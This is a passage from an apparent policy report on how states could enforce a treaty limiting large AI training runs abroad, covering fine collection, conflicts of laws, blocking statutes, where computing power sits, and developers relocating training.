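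The total for individuals averages about 29 a year since 1999, or less than one a year per party. The rate fell from roughly 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD links the recent increase in sanctions, much of which involves companies, to wider use of settlements without a trial. These figures include cases in which part of the bribery happened at home, so the number that depended on nationality alone must be smaller. The number of undetected bribes is unknown.

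Better laws do not necessarily produce more cases. Belgium extended its limitation periods and made it easier to prosecute companies for corruption abroad, yet it had convicted only five individuals since 2013 and punished no companies, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*. The National Law Review's *Italy's Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025) explains that a five-year limit has ended many Italian cases against companies before judgment. The OECD found that Italy had fully carried out only 18 of 48 recommendations.

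Some governments coordinate their enforcement. Germany and the United States announced parallel settlements with the engineering company Siemens in 2008, and an OECD study counted 31 such coordinated cases up to March 2026, according to law.anticor.world (2026). Coordination would work well against a developer with offices in several treaty states, since each state could collect the evidence on its own territory. It would do little about the engineer who has emigrated, because companies settle partly to protect their ongoing business, an incentive the engineer may lack.

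### Fining foreign firms that have no local assets

Market-based rules often apply to companies that the regulator cannot physically reach. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs collected online. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €100 million in total, and the company has neither challenged those decisions in court nor paid. In 2023 France added a penalty of €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it held. Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reports that Clearview says it has no customers or premises in France.

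The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, and issued four enforcement orders that effectively require the company to stop its work in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). It also began investigating whether it could hold the company's owners personally liable, as DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Clearview €30.5m for database* (2024) reported. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors succeeded, the managers could face prison, especially if they travelled to Europe. An AI statute could also make executives personally liable for ordering a run, because even a company with no foreign assets may have directors who want to attend conferences abroad.

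In Britain, Clearview has fought the penalty, and the courts have not settled whether the law applies to it. The regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and no judgment had been reported by early December.

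Clearview argues that British data protection law does not cover its work for foreign governments. A developer in C that trained models only for C's security services could make a similar claim, so a treaty should specify whether private contractors share their government's exemption.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has had the same trouble collecting fines under the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to websites with British users wherever the owner is based. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total, according to a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Some of the fines were recent, and Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services, most of them overseas, so larger firms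 may well have a better record.

If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026), it must find people or assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little about them.

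The American message board 4chan is the best-known example. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering requests for information, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, most of it for failing to check users' ages. 4chan argued that the demands had no legal effect in the United States, partly because Ofcom had emailed them instead of using the mutual legal assistance treaty, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*.

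4chan and another forum sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from enforcing the act against them. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, was immune. Curcio (2026) points out in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States. American courts do not have to enforce foreign penalties, and 4chan could raise its free speech arguments if Ofcom tried to collect there. In October, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026) quotes this as an admission of failure in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. However, he is 4chan's lawyer, and Ofcom has not dropped the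 fines.

A regulator can still influence a company that does not pay. One pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. Ofcom had received only £135,000 in total payments by early October, so the provider cannot have paid in full by then. But Ofcom can ask a court to block a site only while the provider is still breaking its duties, not for an unpaid fine alone. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this. An AI statute could include a power, from the start, to bar a foreign developer with an unpaid penalty from selling any model in A.

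Large companies with local assets also delay payment. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), because a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. Many of these companies have large offices in Dublin, so Ireland will probably collect the fines that survive appeal, whereas Clearview's European fines may never be paid.

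An AI treaty could require member states' courts to enforce fines imposed by other members. EU members already do this for many financial penalties under a 2005 decision. Without such a clause, a developer based in one treaty state could refuse to pay a fine from another, much as 4chan has refused to pay Ofcom's.

### A simple model of the expected penalty

The deterrent effect of a law can be estimated roughly with one formula:

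> Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the state can reach the person or assets × penalty

The table applies the formula to the developer and the engineer. All the numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate from data.

| Case | Detection | Reach | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with most assets in A, C outside the treaty | 60% | 90% | $1 billion | $540 million |
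| Same developer after moving most assets to C | 60% | 10% | $1 billion | $60 million |
| Developer with most assets in A, C inside the treaty | 80% | 95% | $1 billion | $760 million |
| Emigrant engineer, C outside the treaty | 30% | 10% | 10 years in prison | 0.3 years |
| Emigrant engineer, C inside the treaty | 60% | 70% | 10 years in prison | 4.2 years |

With these numbers, C's membership raises the developer's expected penalty by about 40% and multiplies the engineer's by 14. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the difference in scale does not depend on them much. A can already detect and punish most offences by a developer whose money is in A, so C's help cannot add much. A can do very little about the engineer until C cooperates.

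A longer prison sentence is a poor substitute for that cooperation. Doubling the engineer's penalty to 20 years raises her expected penalty outside the treaty only from 0.3 to 0.6 years. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity does, so the formula probably overstates the value of a long sentence that A is unlikely to impose.

The formula also leaves out what the engineer loses if A identifies her but cannot arrest her. She may be unable to visit her parents or travel to any treaty state. Suppose she considers that as bad as one year in prison. Her expected penalty outside the treaty is then 0.3 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.57 years, nearly twice the original figure. Exile could be much worse for someone with close ties to A, and might deter her more than the small risk of prison, but it could mean almost nothing to someone who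 has already moved her family to C.

A purely commercial developer would compare the expected penalty with its expected profit. If a forbidden run were worth $2 billion, the fine would have to exceed $3.7 billion (2 ÷ 0.54) to deter a developer with its assets in A. Once the developer had moved its assets, the fine would have to exceed $33 billion, which few companies could pay. A could prevent this by requiring developers to deposit money or provide a bank guarantee at home before they train large models abroad. A could then collect that amount even if the developer moved its other assets.

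## When two states' laws conflict

A nationality clause requires a developer to follow its home state's law as well as local law in every country where it works. The developer can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one, but not when the host state orders what the home state forbids. Governments have sometimes created such conflicts on purpose.

### Overlap, divergence and true conflict

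Two laws overlap when both forbid the same training run, and diverge when one forbids a run that the other permits. They truly conflict when one requires what the other forbids, so a person subject to both cannot obey both.

Courts do not always treat a difference between two states' laws as a conflict. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that American competition law should not apply to agreements that British law allowed. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four, because British law did not require the agreements and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making them. A developer that argued in an American court that state C permits large training runs would probably lose for the same reason.

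State Parties' laws should normally overlap, since each party has to ban the same runs. Several states may then try to prosecute the same run, or each may wait for another to do it. Laws differ on what is banned mainly between parties and non-parties, though parties' laws can also differ for a while if some are slow to adopt a new limit.

True conflict over a run should not arise between parties, because none of them may order what the treaty forbids. Parties' laws can still conflict over information, for instance if A orders a developer to hand over training logs that B's secrecy law forbids it to export. A non-party such as C might create a conflict over the run itself, by commissioning it for its armed forces or by forbidding companies on its territory to obey A's ban.

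The table uses the earlier example of the company in A, the engineer in B and the chips in C. A and B are parties to the treaty, and this time the engineer is a citizen of both A and C.

| Situation | Company | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: C is a party and bans the run | A and C can both prosecute it | A, B and C can all prosecute her |
| Divergence: C is outside the treaty and permits the run | It obeys every law by not ordering the run | She obeys every law by refusing to start it |
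| True conflict: C is outside the treaty and orders the run to go ahead | It breaks A's law if it obeys, and C's if it refuses | She breaks the laws of A and B if she obeys, and C's if she refuses |

A 1930 Hague convention on nationality lets each state treat a person with two nationalities as its own citizen, but bars either state from giving that person diplomatic protection against the other. A can therefore apply its nationality clause to the engineer even if C objects, but if C imprisons her for refusing to work, A has no right under that convention to protect her. C can also rely on nationality to give her orders while she is in B. A government that makes its own citizens obey its ban abroad cannot easily deny C that authority. She is protected in B because C cannot enforce its orders there, but she is much worse off if she lives in C or has family there.

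In *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction of Kawakita, a citizen of the United States and Japan who had abused American prisoners of war while working in Japan as an interpreter. The Court accepted that acts compelled by Japanese law or his job would not have been treason, but nobody had required him to be cruel. An AI statute could likewise excuse an engineer whom another state conscripts, but not one who volunteers.

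### The Fruehauf case

French courts defeated an American order to a French subsidiary in 1965. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and the US embargo on China covered foreign companies under American control. The US Treasury told the American parent to have the contract suspended. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and was likely to claim heavy damages.

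The French directors, a minority on the board, sued the American majority. A commercial court appointed an administrator, Massardy, to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment. The appeal court reasoned that breaking the contract could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work, and that judges should protect a company's interests even against its majority shareholders.

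The appeal court relied on French company law and did not need to decide whether the United States had exceeded its jurisdiction. A court in C could likewise rely on its own company law without deciding whether A's AI statute exceeded A's jurisdiction. If A told a developer to stop its subsidiary's run, and the subsidiary had promised the model to a local customer, a judge in C could put an administrator in charge. A run of 29 days, as in the earlier example with 1,000 chips, would finish well within three months.

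After the ruling, the US Treasury accepted that the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary and dropped the matter. A parent that owed A a duty to take all reasonable steps would have the same defence. This makes the duty fair to the parent, but the duty fails whenever a local court takes away the parent's control. The parent could reduce this risk by keeping something the run needs, such as the training code, in A, so that an administrator could not finish the run.

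### The Soviet pipeline and the Sensor judgment

The same dispute broke out on a larger scale in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to comply with the American ban. The United States then denied American goods and technology to some of the companies that delivered. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

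One contract from that summer reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver because of the American ban. The district court in The Hague ruled on 17 September 1982. According to the report of the case in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021), the court examined nationality, the protective principle and effects as grounds for jurisdiction.

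The court rejected all three. Sensor was Dutch because its founders had formed it under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries recognised companies on that basis, so American ownership did not make it American. Opposing Soviet policy was a foreign-policy aim, not the kind of interest the protective principle covers. A non-American exporter's sale of goods from outside the United States also had no direct and unlawful effect on American territory. The court ordered Sensor to deliver.

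Sensor was a ruling in summary proceedings by a single district court, so it binds nobody outside the Netherlands. Its reasoning on nationality is still hard to rebut, because most states determine a company's nationality by where it is incorporated or has its seat. A government limiting AI would have a stronger case under the protective principle than Reagan had, because a dangerous model might endanger people everywhere, while geophones in Siberia did not endanger Americans. The host state's court would still have to accept the evidence of that danger.

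The Netherlands is now resisting another American measure, the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would push allies to match American export controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions. It would also bar the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". The EU trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to the Chinese state newspaper article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). They object to the lack of consent, so a treaty that the Dutch and American governments had both joined would remove much of the objection.

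### How blocking statutes work

A blocking statute turns a difference between two states' laws into a true conflict by making it illegal for a company to give up business in order to obey a foreign ban. Without the statute, the company could obey both states' laws by giving up that business.

*Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains that the EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, which also restricted non-American companies. The statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. EU companies may not obey those laws, even through a subsidiary, and must tell the European Commission if the laws harm their interests. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the laws, and companies can sue to recover their losses. The Commission may let a company comply if refusal would seriously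 damage the company's interests or the EU's, according to EU Monitor.

The member states set the penalties, which vary widely. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 and the Netherlands treats a breach as a crime, but only a few states have introduced any penalties, according to In Principle's *US secondary sanctions*. A developer facing a billion-dollar fine in A would readily risk a €500,000 fine to avoid it.

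Private lawsuits may matter more. Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, and gave no reason. The EU Court of Justice first interpreted the statute in this case, in December 2021, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022). The Court held that, under certain conditions, a bank in this position could use the statute to have the termination cancelled (Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings*). If the evidence suggests that a company acted to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason. But the national court must also consider whether cancelling the termination would cause the company disproportionate losses. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

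An AI developer could face a similar suit if it stopped renting chips to a customer in C because A's statute forbade the customer's run. Not stating the reason might not protect the developer, since a judge could infer the reason from the date A's law took effect.

### China's rules and their first uses

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its blocking rules, the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, in January 2021. The rules contain no fixed list of foreign laws, so officials assess a foreign measure and may issue a "prohibition order" against obeying it. A Chinese person or company can apply for an exemption, which the ministry must decide within 30 days. If someone obeys the foreign law and this harms a Chinese person or company, the victim can sue for compensation.

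Those rules cover foreign laws that restrict Chinese dealings with a third country. They would cover a ban by A on selling chips from China to C, but less clearly a ban on a training run inside China. A State Council regulation of April 2026, Order 835, has no such limit. It applies to any foreign measure that officials find to be "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". Officials decide this partly by asking whether the foreign state has a sufficient link to the conduct. No organisation or individual may then carry out the measure. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that officials can list foreign companies that help implement such a measure, freeze their assets in China, and extend the penalties to firms they own or control.

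Both instruments came into use in May 2026, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). On 2 May the commerce ministry prohibited compliance with American sanctions on five refineries linked to Iranian trade. The order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries as well as Chinese firms. On 15 May the justice ministry used Order 835 against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, which makes security equipment. The ministry objected to the EU's broad demands for information held in China.

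The Nuctech decision is the closer precedent for an AI statute. A regulator in A that required a foreign developer to disclose its training runs before selling a model would also be demanding records from another country. If C prohibited the developer from disclosing those records, the developer would have to break C's law to sell the model in A.

China has so far issued warnings over AI technology itself. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department advised companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export controls. Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped implement the advice might face legal liability. The ministry based this warning on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which lets injured Chinese companies sue. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* notes that this law has no system of exemptions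 and does not define what counts as helping to implement a foreign measure. A company that stopped buying Ascend chips for ordinary business reasons could therefore have trouble proving its motive.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese groups from obtaining the chips or using them remotely (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)), but it did not announce a blocking order in its statement.

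Article 15 of China's 2021 rules exempts foreign laws whose reach abroad is "provided for in treaties" that China has joined. If an AI treaty expressly required each party to cover its nationals and companies abroad, the exemption should apply. If the treaty referred only to "jurisdiction", Chinese officials could argue that it did not provide for that reach.

Order 835 contains no equivalent exemption. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* shows only that officials must consider whether a measure violates international law, and that states may settle competing claims by treaty or consultation. Negotiators who want China as a party should therefore add a clause forbidding parties to block each other's implementing statutes. The clause should also protect requests for training records, or a dispute like the one over Nuctech could arise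 between parties.

### Why a silent statute may stop at the border

A US federal AI statute could also fail to apply abroad, because American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank in New York over shares they had bought in Australia. They said the bank had relied on false figures from its mortgage business in Florida. The US Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the main US law on securities fraud did not mention foreign transactions.

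Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court first looks for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If it finds none, it asks what conduct the statute focuses on and whether that conduct took place in the United States. If a statute bans "training" a model without specifying whether the ban applies abroad, this second step could defeat a prosecution even if the order came from California, because a judge might decide that the statute focuses on the computation and that the computation happened in C.

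The European Community and 26 of its members accused RJR of helping criminals to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Court found that the American racketeering statute applied abroad to some crimes, because the laws defining those crimes expressly covered foreign conduct. But it held that a private plaintiff could claim damages only for an injury in the United States. Since parts of the same statute can differ in reach, an AI statute should state separately how far its offence, civil penalties, reporting duties and the regulator's power to demand documents each extend.

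British courts also presume that statutes apply only within the country's territory. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office's general power to demand documents did not cover papers kept abroad by KBR, an American company with no fixed place of business in Britain. A regulator investigating a foreign parent company's training runs would have the same problem if Parliament gave it only a general power.

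The American presumption applies even when there is no risk of conflict with foreign law. A statute that doesn't specify whether it applies abroad might therefore not cover a citizen in another State Party, even if that state has an identical ban. American courts try to read statutes consistently with the country's treaties, so a mandatory nationality clause in the treaty would help the prosecutor. Relying on that would be unwise in a criminal trial, where judges often resolve doubts in favour of the accused. Stating in the statute that the offence applies anywhere in the world would avoid the argument without reducing coverage.

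### Consultation and priority for the host state

When several states can prosecute the same conduct, Article 4(3) of the OECD's bribery convention requires them to consult, if one of them asks, with the aim of determining "the most appropriate jurisdiction for prosecution". The paragraph sets no criteria or deadline and does not oblige them to agree.

Such talks can work between governments that trust each other. British and French investigators divided the evidence on Airbus between them by market, and in January 2020 the company agreed to pay Britain, France and the United States a total of about €3.6 billion. Consultation alone does not put any conduct beyond the reach of the law, but it can take time, and a suspect may leave while officials negotiate. An AI treaty should let each state freeze assets and secure evidence during the talks. It could also direct the parties to favour the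 state that holds the chips, the logs and the suspect.

A firmer rule would give the host state the first right to prosecute. NATO countries have used a version of this rule since the 1950s for soldiers stationed in one another's territory. The host can prosecute most offences first, but the soldier's own state has priority for acts on duty and offences against its own forces. In AI cases, the host usually has the data centre and its records, so it can often prove the size of a training run most easily.

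How much A gives up depends almost entirely on whether non-parties receive this priority. If they do, C can permit the training run and decline to prosecute, and A cannot prosecute either. A would lose every case in which its citizen or company trained a model in a permissive state, and the nationality clause is mainly meant to cover those cases. If only State Parties have priority, and lose it after, say, six months without charges, A gives up little, though a party that wanted to protect a local developer could still delay A's case for those six months.

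### Protection from a second trial

The engineer with two nationalities could face trial in A, B and C for one run. If each state could imprison her for ten years, she could face a total of 30 years. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty on the subject, forbids a second trial within one state but generally does not stop another state from trying her again. Within the EU, however, once one member state has finally disposed of a case, the others normally cannot prosecute the same person for the same acts.

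A rule like the EU's would leave a gap in coverage if one party imposed only token penalties. B could fine the engineer €500, and A could not then prosecute her. The statute of the International Criminal Court allows a second trial if the first was meant to shield the accused. An AI treaty could adopt that exception, though A would have to accuse a treaty partner of bad faith to use it. A milder alternative is to allow the second trial but deduct any sentence already served from the new one. This would preserve coverage and prevent the penalties from adding up, but the engineer would have to pay for another defence and live with the uncertainty for longer.

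### Limits based on reasonableness

American courts sometimes limit a statute's reach out of respect for other states. The 1987 Restatement listed factors for judges to weigh, including the links between the person and the regulating state, the importance of the regulation, and the likelihood of conflict with another state. The Restatement (Fourth) no longer treats this balancing as a requirement of international law, though it accepts that courts may interpret a statute to avoid unreasonable interference with other states.

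This approach would rarely help a citizen who deliberately trained a forbidden model, since her link to A is strong. It would cause problems mainly where A's claim is weaker, such as when A applies a ban directly to a subsidiary in C with local investors. Some judges would exempt the subsidiary and others would not, so neither the developer nor the regulator could predict the result. Judges are also badly placed to weigh the danger of a new model against a diplomatic protest. Parliament should make most of these choices itself, for example by placing the duty on the parent and excluding the subsidiary's foreign employees from the offence.

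### A defence of foreign compulsion

None of these rules resolves a true conflict, in which a person faces punishment whatever she does. A defence of foreign compulsion would excuse a person who broke State A's law because State C's law required it.

The American litigation over vitamin C shows how uncertain the defence can be. American buyers accused Chinese manufacturers of fixing prices, and the manufacturers answered that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. China's commerce ministry supported them in court. A jury found against the companies in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the judgment in 2016 out of deference to the ministry. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should respectfully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it as conclusive. The appeal court reconsidered and ruled for the companies again in 2021, 16 years after the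 litigation began. Geopolitechs expects the defence to do worse against American chip controls, because courts tend to side with the government once it invokes national security.

A broad defence would greatly reduce the coverage of A's law. Any non-party could cancel the law's effect on its territory by issuing a blocking order, and a developer might quietly ask for one. The US Supreme Court considered a related problem in 1958. A Swiss company said that Swiss secrecy law prevented it from producing its records. The Court ruled that a judge could not dismiss the company's case solely because it had failed to produce them, since it had tried in good faith to comply. But the Court suggested that a party that had deliberately sought out the legal obstacle would deserve less sympathy.

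The defence in an AI statute could therefore cover people who faced prison or a similarly serious penalty in C, had not sought the order, and had no safe way to leave or refuse. A would give up few prosecutions, because it could seldom arrest a conscripted engineer in C anyway. The defence should be narrower for companies. A blocking order might excuse a developer for failing to shut down its subsidiary's run, but not for sending more money, chips or code from A, or for failing to tell A's regulator about the order.

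## Whether training runs would move abroad

If state A limits training runs only on its own territory and state C does not limit them, a developer based in A can train its next model in C. A would then lose the business and still be exposed to the danger. Renting a data centre in C takes a contract and an internet connection. If A's law also covered its companies' training runs abroad, a developer would have to relocate the company to avoid the limits, which means persuading staff, investors and customers to accept the move.

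### Where the computing power is

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Counting sites gives a different impression. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examined nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. It found 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Chips suitable for training were available in 24 of the 33 countries. This method shows which kinds of chip a site offers but not how many, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges.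 It is therefore a poor measure of national power, though it gives a fair idea of how many places a developer could rent from.

Hawkins and colleagues also ask who owns the data centres and who makes the chips, because a government may be able to regulate a foreign site through its owner or its chipmaker. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that computing power is outside the United States.

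*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of the value was 56%. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5% of the total, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little. The data end in 2024, and the operator is unknown for projects worth 36% of the total.

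From these figures, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54% on American soil to 48% of the 46% abroad. The 54% covers computing in general. With Epoch AI's figures for AI chips, and leaving China out, the same calculation gives about 82% (72% plus 56% of 18%). Both results are rough because money invested is an imperfect measure of computing power.

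A clause that covers A's companies may therefore stop runs by developers who have no link with A. If A is the United States, for example, and a foreign engineer in C rents chips from an American cloud company, A's law does not bind her. But it does bind the cloud company, which can see how many chips she is using and for how long.

National shares of computing power matter less for small runs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. A run at the limit in the MIRI draft would use 1,000 H100s, about 0.006% of that total, for 29 days and cost about $1.7 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A run a thousand times larger would need a million H100s for the same period, and very few places outside the United States could supply them.

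### Why developers already train abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and nearby countries, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. The practice grew steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market (Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*).

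These companies went abroad to use better chips, because American law restricted shipping those chips to China but not renting them to a Chinese customer in Malaysia. They were responding to American limits on chip supply, not to a Chinese limit on training.

Ordinary business reasons also play a part. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Caixin's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) attributes the boom partly to the rivalry between the United States and China and partly to companies wanting computing power near their users. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also mentions laws that require companies to keep data in the country.

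American developers have gone to the Gulf mainly for electricity and capital. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined its first project. No American law limited the size of training runs, so the developers were not going abroad to avoid such a limit. The project also depended on the US government's permission to export the chips.

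The evidence shows that developers will readily put computation abroad when that is cheaper or faster. No state has yet imposed a treaty limit, so the evidence does not show how many would do so to avoid one.

### The American proposal of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his officials. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that he first said the government would not allow such projects, then said companies could go ahead but would have to pay. He also said that his administration would stop a proposed site in Finland. By early December he had issued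 no order to carry this out, and a new tax would normally need an act of Congress.

Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them". Another security concern is physical attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

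A tax like this would help a treaty on training by keeping more computation where American inspectors could enter without asking another government. But if American companies withdrew from foreign sites, local or Chinese operators might replace them, and the United States would lose the jurisdiction it had because the operators were American. Richardson and colleagues suggest the opposite policy, encouraging American firms to keep operating data centres in strategically important countries. A tax on construction might also miss a developer that rents from a foreign owner, and a rich developer could pay the tax and build abroad anyway.

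### Four routes out

A developer that wants to avoid A's limit can rent chips in C, use a subsidiary there or move its seat. Its staff can also emigrate and start again. In the table, C is outside the treaty and permits the run. Each column adds to the coverage of the one before.

| Route | Territory only | Nationals added | Domestic firms added | Controlled subsidiaries and market access added |
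|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in A train on chips rented in C | Only if A forbids ordering or operating a run as well as hosting it | Covers citizens who take part | Covers the company too | Covered |
| A subsidiary in C trains on its own initiative, with local staff | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, since the subsidiary is C's company | Covered through the parent |
| The company moves its registration and management to C | Not covered | Covers only managers and staff who are citizens of A | No change, since the company is no longer A's | Also covered if owners in A control it; otherwise A can bar sales of the model |
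| An engineer emigrates and keeps her nationality | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An engineer emigrates and renounces her nationality before the run | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | A can bar sales of the model |

Coverage does not guarantee punishment, as the earlier calculation of expected penalties illustrated.

Renting computing power abroad is the easiest route, because the developer keeps its offices, staff and customers in A and needs only a foreign supplier. Setting up a foreign subsidiary takes more effort, but many developers already have several.

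### Moving the company: the Manus case

Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis, launched in March 2025. The company behind it had Chinese founders and most of its staff in China. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and the US Treasury made inquiries under its rules on investment in Chinese AI. By the summer, the company had moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and dismissed most of its staff in China. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

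China continued to assert authority over the company after it left. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition on security grounds and told the parties to undo it.

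Manus is only a partial precedent. It built its product largely on other companies' models, so no frontier training run moved with it, and it seems to have moved more for American money and customers than to escape Chinese AI rules. The case shows that a new headquarters offers limited protection while the founders still visit their home country or its government can claim an interest in the technology. China's strongest leverage was territorial, because the founders were within its borders.

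A state could try to control such moves by requiring a permit before a developer sent model weights or training code to a non-party. The United States announced an export control on some model weights in January 2025, but decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. It formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An export permit would be easier to enforce than a ban on moving the company, but it could not stop engineers from leaving with what they remember.

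### Emigration and giving up nationality

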